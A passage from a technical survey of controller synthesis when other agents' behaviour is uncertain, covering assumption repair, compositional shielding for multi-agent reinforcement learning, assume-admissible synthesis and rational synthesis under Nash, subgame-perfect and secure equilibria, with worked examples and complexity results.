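Sufficiency alone is a poor test of an assumption. $P$ itself is always sufficient, because assuming success leaves the system nothing to do. "The system eventually sends signal $o_1$" is also sufficient for any specification, because the system can make the assumption false by never sending the signal. Brenguier therefore concentrates on ensurable assumptions, which the environment has a strategy to satisfy. He proves that the weakest of these correspond to the system's admissible strategies, those that no other strategy weakly dominates. An algorithm can compute such an assumption in time exponential in the size of the specification's automaton, and almost all of that time goes to solving the underlying game.

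His example is a sender that transmits packets over an unreliable network and waits for acknowledgements. Without assumptions about the network, the specification is unrealizable, because every packet might be lost. It is enough to assume that a packet sent repeatedly will eventually be acknowledged, and the familiar protocol of resending until an acknowledgement arrives then works. Assuming that the network never loses two packets in a row is stronger, and the guarantee would lapse at the second consecutive loss.

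There may be infinitely many weakest assumptions, none of which contains another. In CROSSING, every strategy loses to some opponent, so each strategy needs its own assumption. A system that goes at step $k$, or earlier if the other vehicle has already crossed, needs the assumption that the other vehicle does not first move at step $k$. A system that waits for as long as it takes needs the assumption that the other vehicle eventually moves. Choosing an assumption therefore means choosing which opponent the system will fail against. Designers cannot settle that choice mathematically, although "the other driver will go eventually" is easier to believe than "the other driver will not go at step 7". Brenguier suggests letting designers give examples of behaviour the system should allow, which narrows the options.

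Whether the other agents can keep an assumption also depends on what they can observe. An environment that reacts to the system can ensure that "signal $i_1$ eventually occurs exactly when signal $o_1$ does". If the inputs come from a file already on disk, they cannot adapt to the system's outputs, so an assumption has to concern the inputs alone.

Sometimes an assumption turns out to be false after deployment. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, look for revised assumptions that allow the observed violation while losing as few guarantees as possible. They point out that designers may have written the original assumptions mainly to make the controller realizable, with less concern for whether they were true.

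In one example, an arbiter gives two components access to a shared bus, which a third party can lock. The arbiter must eventually serve every request, never serve both components at once, and never give access while the bus is locked. The original specification assumes that the bus is never locked. When somebody does lock it, an earlier repair method drops both this assumption and the ban on giving access during a lock, so the controller ignores the lock. Two better repairs keep every guarantee. One assumes that the bus is unlocked whenever a component has access, and the other assumes only that the bus is unlocked infinitely often.

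The first repair needs care because it mentions the arbiter's own output. If the third party sets the lock first at each step and keeps it on forever, the arbiter can satisfy the plain implication only by giving access anyway, which breaks the assumption and the guarantee at the same moment. The second repair avoids this problem because the third party can always unlock the bus again, and the arbiter can wait. Across five case studies, Georgescu and colleagues found repairs that preserved all the original guarantees. These repairs accommodate violations that someone has already seen, so they are less reassuring if the other agents are looking for new ones.

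### Agents with a common designer

Assumptions about other agents are easier to defend when one designer controls all the agents, because the designer can make one agent's guarantee another agent's assumption. Assume-guarantee synthesis, which Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger introduced in 2007, builds two processes that together satisfy both specifications. Each process must also meet its own specification when paired with any other program that meets its partner's specification.

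Bloem and colleagues give the example of a process that has to copy another's signal one step later. If the other process happens to signal every third step, a copier on a fixed three-step timetable works, but only with that partner. A copier that reads the signal and repeats it works with any partner that keeps to its specification, so only the second copier qualifies.

The same problem is worse with learning agents, because nobody knows in advance what they will learn to do. Shields make these agents manageable by blocking or replacing unsafe actions at runtime, so an agent can still learn any behaviour that uses only the remaining actions.

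*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extends shielding to teams of learning agents. Its central shield checks the team's joint action and, if it is unsafe, changes as few agents' actions as possible. For example, if one robot stays put and its neighbour tries to move into the same cell, the shield makes the neighbour stay as well and gives it a small penalty to learn from. Computing a central shield takes time exponential in the number of agents. The paper's second method uses several shields, each covering part of the agents' joint state space, and agents join and leave them as they move.

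Giving each agent its own shield would take less computation and need no communication, but separate shields can be far too strict. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a minimal example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. Only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team earns most from (1, 0). If each shield has to allow for anything the other agent might do, both shields block 1, and the team is left with (0, 0). If the second agent promises always to choose 0, the first agent's shield can rely on that promise and permit 1, so the team can choose (1, 0) without ever reaching (1, 1).

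### Promises in a fixed order

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) arranges the agents' promises of good behaviour in a sequence. The first agent's shield relies on no other agent's promise, the second may rely on the first agent's, the third on the first two, and so on. This order prevents two agents from each using the other's safety to justify its own.

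Their main example is a line of ten cars, and the designer controls the last nine. Each controlled car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and has to keep that gap above 0 and below 200. A car cannot ensure this alone, because if the car behind hits it, it stops and can no longer control the gap in front. The last car has nothing behind it, so its shield needs no assumption. Every other controlled car relies on the car behind not to hit it, much as human drivers do.

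Writing in this assumption makes the computation much faster. For three cars, two of them controlled, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. With the maximum gap reduced to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate ones took 3 seconds. For the full range of gaps, a single car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controlled cars could use a copy of it.

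The promises also helped the agents learn. Because they limited how its neighbours could affect it, each car could train in turn instead of alongside all the others. The cars were trained to minimize the sum of the gaps over 100 seconds. Cars trained in this way reached a total of 26,435, while shielded cars acting at random averaged 71,871. Training one policy to control all nine cars at once barely improved on random behaviour. MAPPO, a standard learning method without shields, reached 16,854 in its best run, but it did so by driving so close that it risked a crash. Penalties for unsafe steps often pushed its total above 100,000. The trained shielded cars did worse than MAPPO's best run but had no safety violations in the evaluation.

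In a second example, ten chemical production units pass material to one another and to two consumers. The safety rule requires only that the last two units never run empty, but one of them cannot ensure this if its suppliers run dry. Brorholt and colleagues therefore required every unit never to run empty, a stricter condition than the safety rule. Computing the shields took less than a second. The agents trained one after another reached a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a single shielded policy controlling all units and 291 for the best unshielded MAPPO run.

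The approach has two limits. A person has to think of the promises, a task the paper calls "an art", and the promises have to fit into an order without cycles.

### Promises in a circle

Adalat and colleagues remove both limits, at some cost in scale. Their program proposes a promise for each agent, together called a contract, and tests the contract as a whole:

1. Check that the promises together imply the team's safety rule.
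2. Start with all the joint states in which nobody has broken a promise.
3. Delete any state in which it is impossible to give each agent a non-empty list of permitted actions such that every combination of listed actions leads only to remaining states. Repeat until there is nothing left to delete.
4. If the initial state survives, certify the contract. Each agent's list becomes its shield.

This is the worst-case safety algorithm, except that the lists now limit what the others can do. The circular reliance is not a problem because the proof goes one step at a time. All promises hold at the start, and if they have held so far and every agent picks from its list, they hold after the next step too.

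The same reasoning would fail for liveness. Two vehicles at a crossing could each promise to cross eventually if the other does, and both could then wait forever without breaking a promise. The method therefore allows only safety conditions as promises.

During training, a selection rule tries out the certified contracts and favours those with the highest team reward, switching only between episodes. Since it never chooses an uncertified contract, the search for reward cannot compromise safety. Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks against a range of other learning methods, with 15 variants in all:

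| Benchmark | Safety rule | Separate shields for the full rule? | Contracts tried | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | Gaps stay within limits | Yes | 12,001 | 22 |
| Trains (Flatland) | No train ends up deadlocked | Yes | 4,097 | 337 |
| Foraging | No failed attempt to load food | Yes | 4,097 | 390 |
| Route-laying (Connector) | Nobody blocks a reserved route | No | 4,097 | 81 |
| Pressure Plate | The runner can always get back | No | 2 | 1 |
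| Warehouse (RWARE) | Empty robots give way in the queue | No | 1,369 | 16 |

In three of the six, no set of separate shields could enforce the rule. In Pressure Plate, for example, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to the goal, and the runner must always have a way back until it gets there. A separate shield has to allow for the holders walking away, so it never lets the runner through a door. With a contract in which the holders promise to stay until the runner arrives, the runner can go through. In the warehouse, none of the certified contracts required more than the safety rule itself; it was enough that each robot could rely on the other to keep its share.

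Where separate shields did exist, agents using contracts earned more reward than agents using those shields, and came close to a shielded team under central control. The paper presents these results as learning curves averaged over three runs, so the gain is hard to state as a single number. Training took about as long as with ordinary shields (0.73 hours versus 0.77 in the platoon, for example), not counting the search for contracts beforehand.

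The circular method is more general, but that search scales poorly. Step 3 works on the joint states of the whole team, whose number grows exponentially with the number of agents, while the ordered method works on what one agent can see. The benchmarks have at most three controlled agents, and their platoon has three cars with a small range of speeds and gaps, so the platoon results are not comparable with those for ten cars.

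### When an agent breaks its promise

Both safety proofs assume that every agent stays within its shield. If one agent leaves its shield, the proof no longer covers the team, and the agents that relied on its promise may be worse off than if it had made none. In the example with two agents, the first chooses 1 only because the second has promised to choose 0. If the second also chooses 1, the unsafe combination occurs, whereas worst-case shields would have kept the first agent at 0. In Pressure Plate, if the agent holding the plate down walks off, the door shuts behind the agent that went through.

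How far the damage can spread depends on the structure of the promises. Under the ordered rule, agents earlier in the sequence than the one that breaks its promise keep their guarantees, because their proofs don't rely on that promise. Later agents may lose theirs. In the platoon, a car that rams the one ahead can leave that car unable to keep its own promise to the next. The circular theorem gives no such partial guarantee, because any agent may depend on any other. A particular contract might limit the damage, but the designer would have to prove that separately. Neither paper tests what happens after a broken promise.

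Because the shield runs inside each agent's control loop, an agent that learns undesirable behaviour still keeps its guarantee unless the software fails, someone tampers with it, the model of the world is wrong, or the agent cannot work out its permitted actions from what it observes. Relying on these guarantees is therefore reasonable for a fleet whose owner installs and maintains every shield, but much less reasonable for vehicles that belong to strangers. Brorholt and colleagues' platoon includes one vehicle that the designer does not control, the front car. The shield of the car behind it relies on no guarantee from the front car, so it has to allow for every acceleration in the front car's model.

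## What if other agents only avoid strategies that are plainly worse for them?

The designer can't rely on shields in strangers' vehicles, but it is often fairly clear what the strangers want. The most modest way to use this knowledge is to assume that an agent never picks a strategy if another would serve it at least as well in every case and better in some. The designer doesn't have to predict which of the remaining strategies an agent will pick, or suppose that the agents have guessed one another's plans. Equilibrium play is a much stronger assumption. Even for two-player zero-sum games, its usual justification relies on the players knowing about one another's rationality and beliefs, as Brandl and Brandt (2026) note in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*.

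### Admissible strategies

Let $\varphi$ be an agent's goal, written as the set of plays that achieve it. Let $\tau$ and $\tau'$ be two of the agent's strategies, and let $\rho$ range over everything the rest might do. Then $\tau'$ weakly dominates $\tau$ if

$$\forall \rho:\; \text{play}(\tau,\rho)\in\varphi \Rightarrow \text{play}(\tau',\rho)\in\varphi \quad\text{and}\quad \exists \rho:\; \text{play}(\tau,\rho)\notin\varphi \text{ and } \text{play}(\tau',\rho)\in\varphi.$$

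A strategy $\tau'$ weakly dominates $\tau$ if it succeeds whenever $\tau$ does, and in at least one case where $\tau$ does not. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy of the same agent weakly dominates it.

Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur (2015) turned this into a rule for building systems in *Assume-Admissible Synthesis*. The system's strategy $\sigma$ has to meet two conditions:

1. $\sigma$ is admissible for the system's own specification.
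2. $\sigma$ satisfies the specification against every combination of admissible strategies by the others.

The set $B$ in the guarantee now consists of the other agents' admissible strategies. For the usual kinds of goal, every agent has at least one admissible strategy, so $B$ is never empty. The guarantee still covers conspiracies in which each agent's strategy is admissible for its own goal.

If every agent follows a strategy that meets both conditions, every agent achieves its goal, because each is one of the opponents the others have prepared for. Condition 2 alone does not ensure this. Brenguier and colleagues give a game in which one agent makes a poor move because any sensible partner would correct it afterwards. But the partner has planned a poor reply for that situation, because no sensible agent would create it. Each strategy succeeds against every admissible opponent, but when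 the two are used together, neither agent reaches its goal.

### CORRIDOR becomes solvable

In CORRIDOR, the other agent can give way in the first round, in any later round, or never. If the robot parks, all of these strategies fail, because the robot never visits Passage. If the robot goes to Junction, every strategy that eventually gives way succeeds, and waiting forever fails. Giving way therefore weakly dominates waiting forever. All the strategies that give way do equally well, so they are all admissible.

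Going to Junction is admissible for the robot because it succeeds whenever the other agent gives way, while parking always fails. It also succeeds against every admissible strategy of the other agent, so both conditions hold and the robot is guaranteed to visit Goal infinitely often. In the survey that CORRIDOR comes from, Brenguier and colleagues point out that the other agent can defeat this strategy only by staying put forever. The assumption rules out this behaviour, which made the specification unrealizable.

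The guarantee has no deadline. Giving way in round one million is as good for the other agent as giving way in round one, so both are admissible, and a robot that has to reach Goal within a hundred rounds gets no guarantee. If the other agent valued its own time, delay would be a dominated choice and a deadline would follow. The designer would then have to know that the agent values its time, as well as where it wants the robot to go.

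### Weak or strict dominance

Assuming only that the other agent avoids strictly dominated strategies would not have helped the robot. Judged from Start, waiting forever is not strictly dominated, because giving way does no better if the robot parks. Waiting forever is strictly dominated when judged from Junction, because the robot has no choices left there and giving way is certain to succeed.

The same difference shows up in R-ATL, Li and colleagues' extension of ATL. In R-ATL, the claim that the other agent can keep the robot away from Goal forever using a strategy that is not strictly dominated is true at Start and false at Junction. Assuming that the other agent avoids strictly dominated strategies would therefore give the robot no guarantee at Start, where it decides whether to set off, but would give it one a move later at Junction.

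Repeating the elimination does not help either. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which deletes every strictly dominated option, then any that have become strictly dominated as a result, and continues until nothing changes. Applied to CORRIDOR from Start, it deletes nothing, not even the two bad strategies. Waiting forever is no worse than giving way if the robot parks, and parking is no worse than going if the other agent waits forever.

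An agent that is certain the robot will park loses nothing by planning to wait forever, so the plan would not be irrational even though it is weakly dominated. Excluding it assumes that agents also care about how they would do in cases they consider very unlikely, which is a little more than rationality requires. In CORRIDOR this extra assumption seems mild, because an agent that thinks again once the robot stands at Junction has a plain reason to give way. It would be riskier if the agent had fixed its plan in advance and could not revise it.

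An earlier logic, ATLP ("ATL with plausibility"), lets the person writing a formula choose the rationality assumption, whereas R-ATL has strict dominance built in. Bulling, Jamroga and Dix presented ATLP as an extension of ATL in *Reasoning about Temporal Properties of Rational Play*. An ATLP formula can describe a set of plausible strategy combinations, such as the Nash equilibria or the combinations of undominated strategies, and then state what agents could bring about if they played only those. This flexibility makes formulas harder to check. *Model Checking Rational Play*, by Jamroga and Bulling, shows that checking an ATLP formula is complete for the class $\Delta_3^P$, which is believed to lie well beyond NP, whereas plain ATL is quick to check.

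### Finding the admissible strategies

An algorithm cannot compare infinitely many strategies in pairs. Brenguier and colleagues instead give every agent its own winning, pending and losing regions, like those of the worst-case analysis, and value each state at 1, 0 or −1 accordingly. In CORRIDOR the values are:

| State | Value for the robot | Value for the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
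| Junction | 0 | 1 |
| Passage, Goal | 1 | 1 |
| Parked | −1 | −1 |

In a turn-based game, an admissible strategy can produce a play exactly when the play meets these conditions for the agent in question:

- The agent never moves to a state with a lower value for itself.
- If the play keeps returning to states of value 1, the agent achieves its goal.
- If the play keeps returning to states of value 0, the agent either achieves its goal or keeps giving the others a chance to help, by returning to states where another agent chooses between at least two next states that both leave the goal possible.

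Parking breaks the first condition because it lowers the robot's value from 0 to −1. If the other agent waits forever, its value stays at 1, but the agent breaks the second condition because it could ensure its goal and never does. A robot stuck at Junction meets the third condition. It has gone to the one place where the other agent can help, so its failure does not come from a dominated choice.

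The algorithm then builds a new zero-sum game from these conditions. The system must meet its own conditions, and it must satisfy its specification in every play in which the other agents meet theirs. The second requirement is again an implication, but the system cannot satisfy it by forcing the other agents to violate their conditions. Whatever the system does, they have admissible strategies, and any play that results from those strategies meets the conditions.

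How long this takes depends on the goals. For Büchi objectives, which require an agent to visit some set of states infinitely often, as both goals in CORRIDOR do, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. For Muller objectives, which can impose any condition on exactly which states recur forever, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it can be solved with polynomial memory but presumably takes exponential time in the worst case. Brenguier and colleagues prove that both bounds are optimal.

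### CROSSING stays unsolved

In CROSSING the vehicles choose at the same time, so the conditions above do not settle which strategies are admissible. Basset, Geeraerts and colleagues (2017) extended the theory to such games in *Admissibility in Concurrent Games*. They compare two moves by the values of the states to which each could lead, one choice of the other agents at a time. At the start of CROSSING, with the specification "never collide and eventually cross", the system faces this table:

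| The system | If the other vehicle moves | If the other vehicle waits |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | Collision (−1) | Across (1) |
| Waits | The road is clear, so the system can cross (1) | Nothing has changed (0) |

One move dominates another only if it leads to at least as high a value in every column. Waiting is better in the left column and moving is better in the right, so neither dominates. The same table applies after any number of rounds in which both vehicles have waited. Moving at step 1, moving at step 7 and waiting until the other vehicle has gone are therefore all admissible for both vehicles. Admissibility rules out only staying at the line after the other vehicle has left, when crossing carries no risk.

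None of this helps the system, because the opponents that defeated it in the worst case, one that moves at the same step and one that never goes first, both have admissible versions. The specification is therefore still unrealizable. Adding a preference for crossing early would not change this. Waiting for the other vehicle is the only plan that never collides, so no other plan does as well in every case.

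Randomness does not help either. Moving with a small probability at each step keeps collisions rare, but Basset and colleagues count a strategy as successful only if it succeeds with certainty or, in their second version, with probability one. By that measure, flipping a coin between moving and waiting is worse than choosing either one, because the flip succeeds with probability one only if both choices would. The word "dominated" therefore needs care, since here it applies to the strategy closest to what a sensible driver would do.

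Which of two strategies is worse can depend on whether success means winning with certainty or with probability one. In Basset and colleagues' running example, a player reaches a stage where it has to match an opponent's choice between two options, and it can try as often as it likes. Flipping a coin each time eventually succeeds with probability one, while always choosing the same option fails if the opponent always chooses the other. The coin flip therefore dominates if success means probability one. If success means certainty, always choosing the same option dominates, because it is certain to work against an opponent who chooses the same thing, while the coin flip could go wrong every time and so never counts as a success.

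CROSSING needs a change in the other driver's goals rather than a cleverer solution rule. Suppose the other vehicle faces a stop sign, and its driver would rather wait forever than pay the fine for crossing first. Waiting until the system has crossed then weakly dominates every plan to go first, so the system can drive across at step 1 with a guarantee. The guarantee is only as good as the designer's knowledge of the fine and of how much the driver minds paying it.

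### Compared with "win if the other agent does"

A simpler rule uses the other agent's goal as the assumption in $\text{Ass} \rightarrow \text{Gua}$, so the system has to succeed only in plays where the other agent achieves its goal. In CORRIDOR, a robot that parks satisfies this rule because the other agent's goal fails along with the robot's. Brenguier and colleagues use this example to show the rule's weakness. Parking fails both conditions of the assume-admissible rule.

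Assuming admissible strategies also rules out the trivial solution in the request-and-grant example, where a system could satisfy the implication by never granting anything. If we treat the assumption as the environment's goal, every admissible environment strategy sends a first request, because an environment that never sends one is sure to fail. A system that never grants then violates its own specification. This holds even if the grant only has to come eventually, the version on which the stricter reading in GR(1) synthesis failed.

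The implication has no such loophole when the other agent can ensure its goal whatever the system does. For two-player games of this kind, Brenguier and colleagues prove that whenever the implication has a solution, the assume-admissible rule has one too. In CORRIDOR, the other agent can ensure its goal from Junction but not from Start, where the robot can still park. So the implication is safe to use from Junction on, while the assume-admissible rule already works at Start.

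The two rules cover different opponents, though, and neither covers all the opponents the other does. An admissible opponent may fail to reach its goal, perhaps because a third agent got in its way. The assume-admissible guarantee still holds against that opponent, while the implication allows the system to do anything. An opponent that gives up certain success for a gamble may get lucky and reach its goal. The implication then protects the system, but the assume-admissible rule gives no guarantee because the opponent's strategy was dominated. Opponents that take needless risks are quite realistic, so the newer rule is not a strict improvement for a designer who expects to meet them.

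### No need to agree on a plan

Each agent has a set of strategies that meet both conditions of the assume-admissible rule, and any choice of one strategy from each set is a solution. Brenguier and colleagues call a set of solutions with this property rectangular. Different teams can therefore build the components separately, and each team can later replace its component with another from the same set. If some agents play admissible strategies from outside their sets, the remaining agents still achieve their goals. The agents need to share only the assumption that everyone plays admissibly.

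Rules that select whole combinations of strategies, such as assume-guarantee synthesis and those based on Nash equilibrium, lack this property. Brenguier and colleagues illustrate the problem with a scheduler in an operating system's kernel and a device driver that requests two tasks. The scheduler must never run both tasks at once. It must run the first task at one of its next two turns after a request, and the second task at exactly its second turn after a request. The driver wants to request each task infinitely often, but never to request a task again before the scheduler has run it. Neither side can ensure its goal alone, since the scheduler could refuse to run anything and the driver could request both tasks all the time.

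Suppose the driver and the scheduler repeat one fixed sequence forever. The driver requests the first task, the scheduler runs it at once, the driver requests the second, and the scheduler skips a turn and then runs it. If either deviates, the other sabotages it from then on. This arrangement satisfies every earlier rule that the paper compares, except the worst-case one. It is still an absurd scheduler, because a driver that requested the tasks in a different order would never get anything done.

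This scheduler fails under the assume-admissible rule because a driver that requests in a different order is still playing an admissible strategy. A scheduler that satisfies the rule runs the first task immediately if both requests arrive together, and otherwise runs each task at its deadline. It works with any driver that doesn't repeat pending requests and always eventually makes new ones. Those are exactly the driver's admissible strategies, so the scheduler's author needs to know the driver's goals, but not how any particular driver behaves.

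A strategy that wins in the worst case also satisfies the assume-admissible rule, so a designer can switch to the rule when a worst-case specification is too strict without losing any solutions. *Dynamic Hierarchical Reactive Controller Synthesis* (2015) does this for controllers arranged in layers. It treats the likely behaviour of a controller's surroundings as if it were their goal, then looks for a controller that wins against every admissible strategy for that goal.

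Algorithms can seldom store every state of a large game, so the usual remedy is to merge similar states and solve the smaller game. Merging alone is not safe here, because a strategy can be admissible in the merged game but dominated in the original, or the other way round. When Brenguier and colleagues compute a strategy for one agent, they therefore allow that agent only moves that certainly preserve its value in the original game, and allow the others every move that might preserve theirs. A strategy that wins under these terms also meets both conditions in the original game. If no strategy wins, the original game may still have a solution that the merging has hidden.

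## What if other agents are assumed to be in equilibrium?

Admissibility left CROSSING unsolved because it did not exclude two opponents, one that moves at the same step as the system and one that never goes first. Each makes sense for a driver who has guessed wrongly about the system. A driver who knew what the system would do would wait if it was about to pull out and go if it was going to wait. Equilibrium excludes both opponents by assuming that nobody guesses wrongly.

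The system will not abandon its strategy $\sigma$ for a better one, so the Nash equilibrium condition, that no agent gains by switching alone, has to hold only for the other agents. $E(\sigma)$ is the set of all choices $\tau$ by the others that meet this condition, given $\sigma$. If there is only one other agent, $E(\sigma)$ is the set of its best replies to $\sigma$. Because the condition covers only switches by a single agent, $E(\sigma)$ can include choices that several agents would gain by abandoning together.

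### One good equilibrium, or all of them

Fisman and colleagues introduced rational synthesis in what researchers now call its cooperative form:

$$\exists \sigma \;\; \exists \tau \in E(\sigma): \;\; \text{play}(\sigma,\tau)\in P.$$

The output is a strategy for the system and a suggested strategy for each of the other agents. If the other agents all follow their suggested strategies, the specification holds and no agent has a reason to deviate.

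Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi (2014), in *Synthesis with Rational Environments*, drop the assumption that the others take any notice of suggestions. In their non-cooperative form the designer chooses only $\sigma$, and the specification has to hold whichever equilibrium the others settle on:

$$\exists \sigma \;\; \forall \tau \in E(\sigma): \;\; \text{play}(\sigma,\tau)\in P.$$

This is the usual form of a guarantee, with $E(\sigma)$ replacing $B$. The cooperative form is weaker because, as Condurache and colleagues point out, it no longer holds if the agents play a different equilibrium, even though they are all still rational.

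The cooperative and non-cooperative forms give different results if we change CORRIDOR so that the other agent only wants the robot to reach Junction and doesn't care what happens afterwards. If the robot goes to Junction, giving way and waiting forever serve the other agent equally well, so both are in $E(\sigma)$. The robot reaches Goal only if the other agent gives way, so its plan satisfies the cooperative form, which requires success in one equilibrium, but not the non-cooperative form, which requires success in all of them. Parking fails too, so the specification is unrealizable in the non-cooperative form.

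Sometimes the system can make cooperation the only sensible reply. Fisman and colleagues describe a file-sharing network with two agents. Each agent's goal is to download infinitely often, and it gains nothing from uploading. Neither can ensure its goal alone, because it can download only when the other uploads. But suppose the system uploads at the first step and then copies its partner's previous action. The partner can then download infinitely often only if it also uploads infinitely often, which achieves the system's goal. Every best reply to this "tit for tat" strategy therefore satisfies the specification, so the strategy meets the non-cooperative condition as well.

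*The Complexity of LTL Rational Synthesis* (Kupferman and Shenwald, 2022) combines the two forms. The designer sorts the other agents into those that will consider a suggested strategy and those that won't, then looks for strategies for the system and the first group that satisfy the system's specification in every resulting equilibrium. The designer can also model a hostile agent by giving it the goal of making that specification fail.

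They also require at least one equilibrium to exist, which the original non-cooperative form did not. When three or more agents move simultaneously and don't randomize, there may be no equilibrium, and the guarantee would then be empty. Existence is still a modest requirement because, as Kupferman and Shenwald note, agents who keep adjusting to one another may never reach an equilibrium even if one exists.

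### An empty threat in CORRIDOR

If neither side in CORRIDOR has made a commitment, the original game has a Nash equilibrium in which both fail to reach their goals. The robot parks, and the other agent plans to wait forever if the robot ever reaches Junction. The robot gains nothing by setting off, since it would get stuck. The other agent gains nothing by changing its plan, since the plan never takes effect while the robot stays parked.

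This equilibrium depends on a threat that the other agent would have no reason to carry out, because once the robot stood at Junction, waiting forever would keep the other agent from reaching its own goal.

Fisman and colleagues show the same flaw in the Ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In one Nash equilibrium, the proposer demands everything and the responder rejects every offer. But a responder offered a share would lose that share by rejecting the offer, so the proposer has no reason to believe the responder would carry out this plan.

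Subgame-perfect equilibrium removes such threats. It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories the strategies never produce. In CORRIDOR, one of these histories is the robot's arrival at Junction. From there, all of the other agent's best plans involve eventually giving way, and a robot that expects this sets off. The robot therefore reaches Goal in every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

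The non-cooperative form reaches the same result without subgame perfection. If the designer fixes the robot's strategy as "go to Junction", the threat to wait forever would actually have to be carried out, and $E(\sigma)$ contains only plans that involve eventually giving way.

Commitment is not enough when the other agents can make empty threats to one another. Suppose a third agent controls a gate between Junction and Passage, and all three agents want the robot to get through. Even if the robot commits to setting off, there is a Nash equilibrium in which the agent at Junction waits forever because the gatekeeper plans to keep the gate shut. The gatekeeper would gain nothing by changing this plan, because the robot never reaches the gate. The robot cannot prevent this equilibrium, so the specification is unrealizable if the others may play any Nash equilibrium. It is realizable under subgame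 perfection, because a gatekeeper with the robot in front of it would open the gate, and the agent at Junction would then give way.

Whether Nash or subgame-perfect equilibrium is the more demanding concept depends on the form of the problem. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so requiring subgame perfection leaves fewer candidates. This makes the cooperative form harder to satisfy, because the designer has fewer good equilibria to suggest, and the non-cooperative form easier, because the system has to withstand fewer bad equilibria.

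Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for SPEs and ω-Regular Objectives*, require the other agents' strategies to be rational only after histories that the system's strategy $\sigma$ allows, and do not require $\sigma$ itself to be rational to carry out. They justify this on the grounds that the system may be a finished program that cannot depart from its code. Such a program can make threats that would not be credible from a person, and synthesis may well find a strategy that relies on them.

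### Secure equilibrium

The agent that only cares about Junction shows another weakness of Nash equilibrium. It could make the robot fail without hurting its own goal, so the equilibrium in which it gives way depends on its goodwill. Secure equilibrium, a concept due to Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Marcin Jurdziński, allows for agents without such goodwill. It is a Nash equilibrium for agents that each want above all to achieve their own goal, and then want the others to fail at theirs.

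If everyone achieves their goal in a secure equilibrium, no single agent can spoil another's success without losing its own. In the original CORRIDOR, the plan in which the robot sets off and the other agent gives way has this property, since the two agents succeed or fail together. With the agent that only cares about Junction, the same plan is not secure. The bad equilibrium in which the robot parks is secure, because neither agent can change the outcome by switching, so assuming that agents are spiteful does not by itself rule out empty threats. Nayak and Schmuck (2024), in *Most General Winning Secure Equilibria Synthesis in Graph Games*, therefore consider only secure equilibria in which every agent succeeds.

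A secure equilibrium works like a contract, usually enforced by punishment. In one example, two agents each want the play to keep returning to a state of their own, and each has chances to send it into a dead end where both fail. The equilibrium prescribes a fixed pattern of moves, and if either agent departs from it even once, the other heads for the dead end. This threat deters a selfish agent, but a component that deviated by accident would trigger the same punishment and cause the whole system to fail.

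Nayak and Schmuck replace the fixed pattern with a new specification for each agent, which requires it never to enter the dead end and to reach its own goal provided that the other agent never enters the dead end either. Each agent can meet this specification whatever the other does. Any two programs that meet their specifications form a secure equilibrium, and neither agent has to retaliate. The specifications also allow every play in which both agents would have succeeded.

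The result resembles the contracts between shielded agents, with the promises worked out from the agents' goals. It also has the same limit, because it is meant for components that one designer builds, and Nayak and Schmuck use rationality only to find sensible specifications. Their algorithm takes exponential time and can miss solutions.

### What the computation costs

If the goals are LTL formulas, the cooperative form takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, which is no longer than ordinary synthesis takes. Fisman and colleagues proved this for both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium. Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi announced the same bound for the non-cooperative form with Nash equilibrium, but Kupferman and Shenwald found that the algorithm behind it needs triply exponential time, and gave another that meets the bound.

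They also found that the cooperative form is easier than ordinary synthesis in one respect. Its running time grows only exponentially with the length of the system's specification, though doubly exponentially with the length of the other agents' goals. The specification has to hold only in the one play that the suggested strategies produce, whereas a worst-case strategy has to satisfy it in every play.

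For non-cooperative synthesis with subgame-perfect equilibria, Bruyère and colleagues turn the question into a game between two Provers and a Challenger. The first Prover plays the system and so proposes $\sigma$. The Challenger plays all the other agents, predicts which agents will reach their goals, and tries to show an equilibrium in which the system fails. Whenever the Challenger moves for an agent, the second Prover may replace that move with another, and the Challenger must then revise its prediction to show that the agent did not benefit from the change. The first Prover sees the moves of the simulated game but not these exchanges, because otherwise it could adjust $\sigma$ to suit the argument. Further steps convert this into a two-player zero-sum game, so the search ends in the same kind of computation as a worst-case analysis.

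The method takes time exponential in the size of the graph and doubly exponential in the number of agents. It takes polynomial time if the number of agents is fixed and each agent only wants to reach some target state. A worst-case strategy for a safety property needs no memory, but a strategy that assumes the other agents are in equilibrium may have to keep track of exponentially many different situations.

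Non-cooperative synthesis becomes much harder when agents compare plays more finely than success against failure. *As Soon as Possible but Rationally*, by Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin, studies agents that want to reach a target at the lowest cost, which is how one would model a driver in a hurry. *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (2026) lets each agent rank plays by any rule that a finite automaton can check. In the table below, NP, PSPACE, EXPTIME (exponential time) and 2EXPTIME (doubly exponential time) run from easier to harder, and parity conditions are a standard format into which any LTL formula can be translated:

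| The agents' goals | Equilibrium | Cooperative form | Non-cooperative form | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL formulas | Nash | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | Kupferman and Shenwald |
| Parity conditions | Subgame-perfect | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in 2EXPTIME | Bruyère and colleagues |
| Reach a target | Nash | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | Bruyère and Raskin |
| Reach a target cheaply | Nash | NP-complete | EXPTIME-hard, perhaps undecidable | Bruyère and Raskin |
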